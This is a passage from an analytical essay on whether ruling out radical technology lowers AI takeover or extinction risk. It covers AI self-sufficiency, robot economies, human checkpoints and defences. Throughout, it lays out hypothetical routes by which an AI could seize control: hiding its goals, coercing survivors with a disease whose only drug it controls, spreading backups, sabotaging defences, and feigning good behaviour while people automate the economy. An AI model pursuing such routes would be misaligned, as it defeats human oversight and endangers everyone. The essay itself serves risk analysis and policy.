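The Dutch could also expect that most of them would survive an occupation. If people believed that an AI meant to kill them all, they would have nothing to gain by surrendering. To get people to surrender, the AI would therefore have to hide that goal or convincingly promise to let them live. And no commander can surrender on behalf of humanity. Even in the Dutch case, the government escaped to London, its navy kept fighting, and the Allies freed the country in 1945.

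The Observatory partly answers this by suggesting that an AI might not need much force. It cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that AI could trap people "behind a curtain of illusions". An AI that shaped what people read and believed might meet no resistance. But the Observatory accepts that this is speculative and that no calculation could settle it. The Dutch surrender isn't evidence for it either, because the Dutch knew who had invaded them.

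The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory's second step, from control to killing. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, using Dutch population records and Dutch police to find them. One defender says in the comments on the Observatory's post that past genocides needed little technology once the killers had control. But those killers were only trying to destroy part of the population, and they relied on other people to help. An AI that wanted to kill everybody would eventually have to do without human police, engineers and farmers. Control would give it time to prepare, for example by ordering people to build the robots that would replace them.

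A critic in the same discussion objects that the Observatory has changed the question, since RAND deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The objection has some merit. RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could exterminate people who were free to hide and fight back, while the Observatory asks whether an AI could first take away that freedom, so both could be right. But RAND's study is about extinction risk from AI in general, which includes the risk that an AI takes over first and kills everyone later. By leaving out this slower route, RAND probably made the risk look smaller than it is, though nobody can tell by how much without knowing how likely the takeover is.

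In a separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition covers incidents far less serious than a takeover, so the report doesn't fill the gap that the Observatory complains about.

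The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to nuclear war, disease and climate change. Under technological pessimism, the only other options would be familiar tools used in ways that nobody at RAND considered.

People often fail to distinguish extinction from loss of control when they estimate the danger. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a probability of "doom" mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Anderson reports that AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and that Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures may not conflict, because many very bad outcomes leave people alive. RAND's findings are a reason to lower the extinction estimate, at least for someone who was imagining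 a sudden attack with known weapons, but they have little bearing on Amodei's.

### Which of these limits would last?

The three threats fit different versions of technological pessimism. Nuclear warheads best fit the version that allows only existing technology, because they are the only weapons of the three that people have already built in large numbers, but RAND thinks they would probably leave survivors. A newly engineered disease falls outside that version, and creating one may take more than ordinary engineering. The greenhouse gases need no invention, but making enough of them would take a much larger industry than exists now.

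| Threat | What protects people | How an AI might get past it without a radical discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People live far from most targets, and the number of warheads is limited | It could have more warheads built, but would still have to find the survivors |
| Engineered disease | Communities can isolate themselves, and the AI would lose its human workers | It would need capable robots, or control that lasted long enough to build them |
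| Potent greenhouse gases | People would probably notice the factories and close them | It would need to deceive people for years, or already control them |

Most of this protection comes from how widely people are scattered, which makes a quick attack very likely to miss somebody, and from the AI's need for human workers, without whom it would not survive even a successful attack. Physics provides little of the protection. It limits how much ash burning cities can produce, but it is physically possible to make the planet uninhabitable with gases people already understand.

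Being spread around the world would protect people much less after a takeover. An AI that ruled every country could count people, move them and control their food supply, and it could take as long as it needed to find those who had escaped. Slow technological development would also offer little protection by then, because a delay helps people only while they can still stop the work.

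## Could AI systems keep themselves running without human workers?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations. Without nanotechnology to replace human workers, an AI would have to become self-sufficient before it could get rid of people without losing power. RAND's researchers list self-sufficiency among the requirements for extinction. Self-sufficiency also determines how much an AI that has won control still depends on the people it controls.

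When critics urged Yudkowsky to talk about engineered pandemics instead of nanomachines, he replied that pandemics could not replace nanomachines in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. His alternative was algae, which are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves. An AI that could reprogram algae to build computers would no longer need people, but that would take a radical discovery. He did not think a moderately smart AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, though he rather expected a superintelligence could.

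The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the same dependence reassuring. In his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argues that a hostile AI would start with no workers, infrastructure or natural resources of its own, and could not easily acquire them in secret. Large factories need permits, and recruits would work out what they were making. If the AI chose a deserted island, it would first have to build ports and airports.

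AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, goes further and argues that killing all humans in anything like today's society would be suicide for the AI. This should deter an AI with long-term goals, because it has to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care, but it would have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts adds that some people kill others and then themselves, so the prospect of dying makes such an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

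### The chain an AI would have to maintain

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it would only have to maintain its power supply and buildings. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra thinks this growth would eventually require new science. Technological pessimism might therefore rule out indefinite growth, but a population that only replaced its worn-out parts could still outlast humanity.

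Machines already do some of the work at every stage.

| Part of the chain | What machines already do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run generators and balance supply with demand | Repair power lines and power stations |
| Cooling and servers | Run pumps and fans, and detect faults | Replace failed servers and leaking pipes |
| Spare parts | Weld, cut and move parts, in some plants with nobody inside | Assemble bundles of wires and fix broken machines |
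| Chip production | Carry out most routine steps | Adjust the equipment and deal with unusual faults |
| Mining | Haul ore in driverless trucks | Maintain the trucks and other equipment |
| Transport | Drive taxis in some cities, stack containers and move goods around warehouses | Handle awkward loads and repair vehicles |

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has tried to measure how much of this work is manual. For his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he took the occupations needed in an economy that only builds more robots, chips and factories, and split them into tasks. More than half of the tasks were unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% involved operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8% involved reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33% required people to move around and use their hands.

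About half of this manual work is done in factories, where engineers can redesign the building to suit robots. Another 32% is done outdoors. The last 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places. By his figures, repair makes up only about 6% of all the tasks (18% of 33%), but the other 94% will eventually stop if nobody does it.

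Binder reports that Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses and that Waymo's taxis operate in more than ten US cities. These robots move things from place to place, which is much easier than repairing a pump. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, partly because human hands contain about 17,000 touch sensors that current robots do not try to reproduce. Binder agrees that human hands are better but doubts that most tasks require them. People with amputated arms farm and weld using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

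The hook example is good evidence that an intelligent worker can manage with crude tools, but weaker evidence that a robot could work for years without human help, since a person with a hook has a body that heals. Binder also admits that he has not checked whether a machine could do each construction task. He mostly judges that the work looks coarse enough for machines.

Chips are probably the hardest part of the chain. Companies such as Google design their own AI chips but depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that has long been the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. AI Impacts points out that each step in the supply chain has only a few important companies, and that engineers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship without writing it down. China also controls 80 to 90% of the world's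 refining of several critical materials, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). An AI that had taken over only Taiwan, China or the United States would still lack part of the chain.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They explain their disagreement in a conversation from June 2026, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

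Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. When he visited six years earlier, the robots already seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repair costs and low profits slowed it down. A humanoid robot would have far more parts that could break. If an elbow motor wore out every week, the robot would not be worth buying, even if it worked well between repairs.

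Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their control software. She estimates that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and smarter AI might make those same bodies much more useful. Waymo's experience is evidence for both Cotra's view and Lee's. Its biggest problem was software, as Cotra says, but Lee points out that its cars handled 99% of cases ten years ago and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

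Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She may be right about the profitable knowledge, but trial and error would be riskier for an AI that had already killed the human workers, because its existing chips would be wearing out while it learned.

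The two disagree less about how fast production could grow. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled output every year, they would be making 100 million a year in 13 or 14 years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Much of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from Lee's belief that nobody is close to that prototype.

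Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands long before it reached zero, with robots doing most of the work and people helping with the rest. Lee doubts this because the jobs are spread across so many places. For example, if a robot at a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be there to help.

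### Starting again with scavenged parts

An AI might not need to run the whole supply chain immediately if it could use the equipment people left behind. Some people who worry about AI imagine a world where all humans are dead and one human-level AI remains, running on a single chip connected to a solar panel and two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, then build more robots from car parts. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years, and with nobody left to attack it, the AI could take decades to learn how to make chips.

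A sceptic in the same debate expected recovery to take at least 300 to 3,000 years. Without people to maintain them, power grids would fail within days, and most generators would break within weeks or months. People have also used up many of the most accessible natural resources, and the AI would have very little computing power to solve these problems.

Much of this disagreement was about electricity. The sceptic had assumed that the AI needed the grid, but after realising that its solar panels were separate, agreed that it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The answer also depends on how much computing a human-level AI needs. 10,000 scavenged chips could run 10,000 workers if each needs only one chip, but if controlling a robot in real time takes all 10,000, they could run only one robot, which could hardly restart an industry.

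Wear might matter less than it first appears. AI Impacts gives AI chips a working life of about five to seven years, while people who expect the AI to recover think careful treatment could make them last for decades. Suppose the AI ran 10,000 chips and wore them all out every five years:

10,000 chips ÷ 5 years = 2,000 chips a year

16 million chips ÷ 2,000 a year = 8,000 years

Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Many would decay in storage long before the AI used them, but the supply is large enough that other things would probably run out first. Running 10,000 chips would take about 11 megawatts, which a solar farm rated at about 55 megawatts could supply if it produced a fifth of its maximum on average. Somebody would have to maintain the farm's batteries and electrical equipment.

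If robots doubled in number every year, two would become a million in 19 years, and a thousand would become a million in ten. But the population grows only if the average robot helps to build more than one working replacement before it breaks. A robot made from car parts may be less precise than the one that built it, and its own copies may be worse still. If so, the population would shrink however many spare chips the AI had. Existing robots are nowhere near able to copy themselves from scrap, so the sceptics have a much stronger case if the premise is limited to existing technology.

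In principle, the AI would not have to copy the present chip industry, which people have designed to make chips cheaply. It could draw circuits with electron beams, which is far simpler but so slow that making chips in bulk might take warehouses with millions of machines. An AI with no customers or competitors could accept that. It would still need pure chemicals, precise equipment and a lot of practice.

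A cautious AI would want to practise running without human workers while people were still alive. AI Impacts argues that this would expose it, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might take the risk anyway.

The AI could also try to keep some people alive to maintain its machines. In one scenario, it releases a deadly disease and controls the only drug, which holds the illness off without curing it. A selected group of survivors then has to work for the AI in return for regular doses. This needs no nanotechnology, though the disease might be hard to make. Whether it could work depends mostly on how many workers the AI needs. Controlling a thousand people this way is imaginable, but tens of millions scattered across the world's mines, ports and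 power stations would have many chances to rebel, and the AI would also have to feed them.

### People may build the robot economy themselves

The strongest reply to Lee is that companies may build everything an AI needs, because robots that replace workers are profitable. An AI could then spend years behaving well while people made it self-sufficient. It would not need to hide an illegal factory, and a test of whether robots could run a power station would look like ordinary business. AI Impacts' point about visible practice is much weaker in that case, since everybody could see the practice and approve of it.

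The financial incentive to replace human workers with robots could be very large. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it worked day and night. Kokotajlo also expects military pressure. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain unheard-of advantages.

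Forethought, the research organisation that studied the limits of computing, put the doubling time of such an economy at about a year in its essay on the industrial explosion. Binder reached a similar figure by another method, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. He discussed the result in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026).

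If an economy made only one product, the calculation would be simple:

growth rate = (1 − *a*) ÷ *k* − *d*

Here *a* is the share of output that production itself uses up as materials, *k* is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose materials use up half of output, each dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents' worth of equipment, and 10% of the equipment wears out each year. The growth rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.7 − 0.1, or about 0.61 a year. Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by this rate gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of products at once and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

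Today's economy cannot grow like this because new factories need new workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots would remove this limit because factories could make the workers too. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers plants that run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, and adds obstacles one at a time.

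| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and deliveries take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

All of these figures are based on existing technology, apart from the AI and robots that replace human labour. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models what happens when producers adapt their methods to robots, for example by building cheaper factories that don't last as long. That shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months if people reinvest everything.

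The first years would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that total output would take about five years to double if the robot economy got all the investment that now goes into physical capital, about 13% of GDP. With only 0.1% of GDP, it would take twelve years. The difference is just seven years because a small robot economy that doubles quickly soon becomes a large one. According to Binder, running out of minerals would not stop growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

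Other economists support the general idea. In a paper revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research. But this result, like Binder's calculation, only describes what happens once automation is complete. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed "very little about its likelihood".

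The tables also average over whole industries. They include the cost of chip-making equipment but cannot show that one company makes an irreplaceable machine, or that a few hundred engineers know how to repair it. Treating the United States as a closed economy also hides its dependence on Taiwan. These gaps matter more to an AI deciding whether it can survive without people than to an economist estimating growth over 20 years.

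Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. This is a good argument that growth would be fast, but the whole economy could still stop if those people died or went on strike. Lee expects many industries to stall at about this point, with machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest, because a simple robot plus a human helper is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. A robot economy could therefore be huge, and its owners very powerful, long before an AI could run it alone.

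If AI systems still needed human workers, people would have some protection against extinction but much less against losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could rule the world while relying on people for important physical work. The systems would not need many skilled supporters. Kokotajlo describes superintelligences that coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, and Lee thinks AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that. They would be more likely to refuse orders from an open enemy than from an employer who paid well.

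### Would human checkpoints hold?

Sceptics often reply that people would have many chances to stop before AI became self-sufficient. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and trace it to several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn it off, though he has since warned about malicious uses of AI. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people, as people depend on plants for oxygen. On this view, only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and people could reconsider at each step towards one.

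Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally. A dangerous superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints, which include people deciding to build it, giving it the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to terrible weapons and failing to switch it off. People can intervene at every checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The conclusion follows, but the sceptic also needs to show that people would intervene.

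Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, spread backups of itself around the world and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. Some of these arguments are less convincing under technological pessimism. An AI could use the money to hire people, but it would still need them. A backup cannot run without a chip and electricity, and an AI that hacked into a missile base would still be unable to repair its own servers. The argument about entanglement remains much more convincing, because people would create the entanglement themselves by relying on AI.

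Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but they warn that people may not recognise a dangerous AI before they build it, and may not cooperate to stop one another. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, and no leading company joined. If companies would not pause when AI was earning them fairly little, Swoboda and colleagues see no good reason to expect more restraint later. But the pause was voluntary, so its failure is weaker evidence of what governments could enforce after a frightening accident.

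Nobody would decide to automate the economy as a whole, which makes it an unusual checkpoint. A mining company would buy better trucks one year, and a chip factory would replace its night shift the next. Each decision could be sensible, and the people making it would have no reason to think about human survival. Regulators can step in when machines visibly fail, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. An AI waiting for its chance would benefit if robots worked well, because regulators would find it much harder to ban them.

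Competition makes stopping even harder. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. With production doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output. Binder concludes that "Someone would say yes." But a willing country might lack chips. The concentration of chip-making that makes the chain so fragile also lets a few governments restrict it, though only until other countries can make the chips themselves.

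Lee proposes not letting AI control weapons or other key infrastructure. One of his readers suggested a stricter rule for robots, which would require a person on site to control every repair robot. Each person could control up to ten, which would keep the work affordable and a human involved. Another reader replied that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot was secretly connected to the internet. They could more easily see whether it had human-like dexterity, so a ban on dexterous robots would be simpler to enforce, although its economic cost would be enormous.

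Governments would at least need to know how close the last checkpoint is, and nobody currently does. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain that sustains AI, count the people it needs and track that number over time. If the number fell from tens of millions to one million, an AI would still depend on a workforce the size of a large city's. She warns that if it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep the AI running.

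## How far should the premise lower the estimated risk?

Without nanotechnology, an AI would depend on human workers for longer and would have to win with weapons that people also own. Both obstacles make takeover less likely. How much less likely depends on what somebody believed before accepting technological pessimism, as a short formula shows:

risk = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that radical technology arrives in time to help an AI, *a* is the chance of takeover if it does, and *b* is the chance of takeover if it doesn't. Both *a* and *b* include the chance that somebody builds a capable AI with the wrong aims. Accepting the premise completely means setting *p* to zero, which leaves a risk of *b*, so the estimate falls by *p* × (*a* − *b*).

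All the numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Illustration | *p* | *a* | *b* | Risk before accepting the premise | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools would rarely be enough | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary tools would work almost as well | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Radical technology already seemed unlikely | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
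| Radical technology would help defenders more | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The first two rows differ only in *b*, but the premise removes more than half of the risk in one and a seventh in the other. No argument against nanomachines can lower the risk below *b*, so the dispute is mostly about *b*. The third row shows why people who never believed in nanotechnology shouldn't find the premise very reassuring: their estimates already mostly leave nanotechnology out. In the last row, accepting the premise increases the risk.

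The slow-development version of the premise lowers *p* without setting it to zero. If it cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first row, the risk would fall to 0.16 instead of 0.10.

*b* also depends on the outcome. Someone might put it at 0.3 for takeover but only 0.05 for extinction, because killing everyone with known weapons is very hard. With *p* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.4 for both outcomes, accepting the premise would lower the estimated risk of takeover from 0.35 to 0.30 and of extinction from 0.225 to 0.05.

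*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes two routes to disaster. AI might destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps through its skill at designing technology, or it might slowly accumulate power and resources. Technological pessimism lowers the estimated risk from the rapid route much more than from the slow one.

Grace also gives a reason to keep *p* low for an AI only somewhat cleverer than people. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single clever AI would probably sell its work and buy slightly more of the technology everybody uses, rather than invent better technology of its own. This is a good argument about one AI, but a hundred million copies could make up a large research project by themselves.

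### Two mistakes in counting scenarios

Some critics refute one takeover scenario and conclude that they have refuted them all. Torres, for example, dismisses AI risk on the grounds that diamondoid bacteria are ridiculous. If Torres is right about the bacteria, *p* should fall, but *b* should not change.

Still, a failed scenario should lower the estimated risk somewhat. If proponents chose diamondoid bacteria as their most convincing example, its failure is a reason to doubt their other examples too, though it matters less if they chose it because it was vivid. Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence would find some other plan also gets weaker each time a described plan turns out not to work, and weaker still if the other plan has to use known tools.

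Proponents make the opposite mistake when they add up many scenarios that share a weak step. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, each with a 5% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

But suppose that all ten routes require robots that can maintain power stations, that the chance of such robots arriving in time is 10%, and that each route would then have a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance on its own, yet the combined chance is much lower:

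0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 10%

Adding a hundred more routes of the same kind would not raise the total above 10%. Without radical discoveries, many scenarios share steps like this. Almost every plan for extinction requires machines that can run without people, and most plans for a coup require many AI systems to cooperate without any of them reporting the others. A gradual handover of control requires neither secrecy nor a conspiracy, so including it should raise someone's estimate more than adding a fifth kind of coup.

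Defenders can make the same mistake with safeguards. Ten protections against a hostile AI offer much less safety than they seem to if the same AI designed all ten.

### Would defenders lose more than attackers?

A world without radical weapons would also lack radical defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised this issue in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

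Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's medicine, which has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that people in such a world would probably wear devices that print and inject protection against a new infection as soon as it appears. He is therefore arguing that *a* in the formula is lower than most people think. If he is right, ruling out radical technology lowers the risk by less than they expect, and could even raise it.

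His more modest defences need no radical discovery. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid automatic testing by three, and a mild boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An 18-fold cut would bring this down to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when the number is below one. But Buterin puts the combined effect at 10- to 20-fold, and a tenfold cut would leave the number at 1.5, so measles would still spread. An engineered disease might also be more contagious than measles, or spread in some other way.

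He is similarly optimistic about hacking. If only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding software flaws, the attacker will break into many systems, but once developers have the tool too, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. Against manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices, starting with politicians and officials. He argues that an AI that was already powerful might decide not to attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily.

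Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build these defences. In his scenario nobody has learned how to make AI loyal, and the best systems all work towards the same hostile goals. They could leave out the defences that would stop them, or build them badly. Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimate of the limits of computing, replied that this would be risky for the AI. If human experts listed the 50 most promising defences and found a good one the AI had missed, they would have some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that the experts would agree on what the evidence meant. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that could stop it.

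Yudkowsky's simpler objection was that people rarely build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by AI. This objection is just as strong under technological pessimism, because even familiar products such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps protect only the buildings where people have installed them.

Buterin and his critics disagree partly because they imagine a takeover happening at different speeds. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks six months would matter little if building the physical equipment for a takeover took years. Technological pessimism supports Davidson's view, because a short lead in intelligence is most valuable when it quickly produces a decisive weapon.

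On balance, the lack of radical technology probably helps people defend themselves against a sudden attack by AI. An attacker can choose the moment and needs a new weapon to work only once, while people have to install a new defence almost everywhere. If neither is available, people avoid the dangerous period between the invention of the weapon and the spread of the defence. They also keep the advantage of already owning the armies and power stations.

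The premise should not lower the estimated risk from dangers that already exist, because it could rule out new defenses against them without removing the threat. For example, someone could modify a known virus with fairly ordinary methods, and the best protection might be a new kind of vaccine that the premise rules out.

Ordinary engineering could also give an AI a large army without nanomachines, though this would take a great many factories. Kokotajlo points out that even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat robots and drones made in the United States and China. He accepts that this might be a messy war rather than the clean victory in his scenario, but he expects the AI to have the better position.

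Grace describes how, if technology had little room to improve, such contests might return to much the same balance after a few rounds. Better advertising would meet better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers. But she notes that competition also leaves a lot of room for superiority, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. Even with limited technology, an AI could out-plan a general who had the same drones, unless the general had an equally good and trustworthy AI adviser.

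### What the premise changes in practice

If an AI could take over within days, only precautions already in place would help. A takeover that needed years of construction would give governments time to change the law while it was happening. It would also be more visible, though people would still have to tell a hostile AI's robot factories from ordinary ones.

The AI would also need more human accomplices, knowing or unknowing. Paying and directing them would leave bank records, contracts and employees with grievances. Rewards and legal protection for people who report suspicious instructions would therefore be more useful than if the AI could work alone with a few vials of protein.

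People might also bargain with AI systems. Davidson suggests that people could reward any hostile system that exposed the others, and that courts and contracts could make the offer believable. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, supports trying this but doubts that people would offer enough. He puts the chance that they would offer large shares of all future resources at under 50%, even if doing so would reliably ensure safety. A commenter adds that people could not check whether a superintelligence intended to keep its side of the bargain. Under technological pessimism, an AI that needs human workers has a practical reason to keep a bargain, at least until robots can replace those workers.

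An AI that can't invent substitutes for existing robots, weapons and chips has to gain control of them to take over. It is therefore especially worth watching how many robots can do repair work without human help, which weapons can fire without a person's approval, and who controls the largest collections of chips.

Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive reliable way to slow dangerous AI. The technology for checking compliance could also make computers harder to hack. He worries that armed forces will demand an exemption, because he regards people close to the military as the main source of risk. The treaty would slow AI less if better software kept reducing the number of chips a capable AI needs.

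He also prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Technological pessimism strengthens the case for armour against familiar dangers, since people know what they are protecting against. But it would be unwise to stop watching for radical weapons altogether while *p* is so uncertain, especially where watching takes few resources.

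The premise also implies smaller benefits than AI companies promise. Someone who believes that no radical discoveries remain can't also expect AI to abolish ageing within a few years. Grace describes a world with little room for improvement, in which science has a brief golden age and then slows down again, except in fields where thinking was the main obstacle. She doesn't expect medicine to be one of those fields. AI could still make people much richer through robots and ordinary engineering.

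This matters when people weigh risks against benefits. In the second row of the table, accepting the premise cuts the risk by a seventh. If it also halved the expected benefits, it would weaken the case for building the AI. Accepting the premise would also weaken the argument for racing a rival country, because the winner would be less likely to gain a decisive weapon.

### How often do people argue about physical limits?

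Technological pessimism will change few minds if people doubt AI risk for other reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They used several language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then grouped the supporting arguments by the mechanism each relied on. Physical limits rarely came up on the optimistic side:

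| Optimistic argument | Times it appeared |
|---|---|
| There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 |
| AI has no evolved drive to dominate | 6 |
| Computing infrastructure takes too long to build for a fast takeover | 2 |
| Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway AI | 1 |
| AI could not survive without human infrastructure | 1 |

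The last three rows cover four of the 101 optimistic arguments in the full list. A broader count would reach nine by adding one argument that AI can't supply the practical skill needed for biological weapons, one that scientific progress keeps getting more expensive, and three that complex systems are too unpredictable for simple extinction stories.

The common objections, such as Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking, would lower *a* and *b* together, so *p* hardly matters to the people who make them. The pessimists' most common argument, which appeared 14 times, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would override or displace humanity. In another 11 arguments, pessimists warned that technologies including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology were growing faster than people's ability to manage them.

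These counts show what podcast guests talk about, which may differ from what specialists consider important. In the whole study, 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, so many guests may have taken radical technology for granted without mentioning it.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, and found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, not from values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Technological pessimism is relevant to recovery because people are more likely to survive a failed takeover, and learn from it, if the AI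 has only ordinary weapons.
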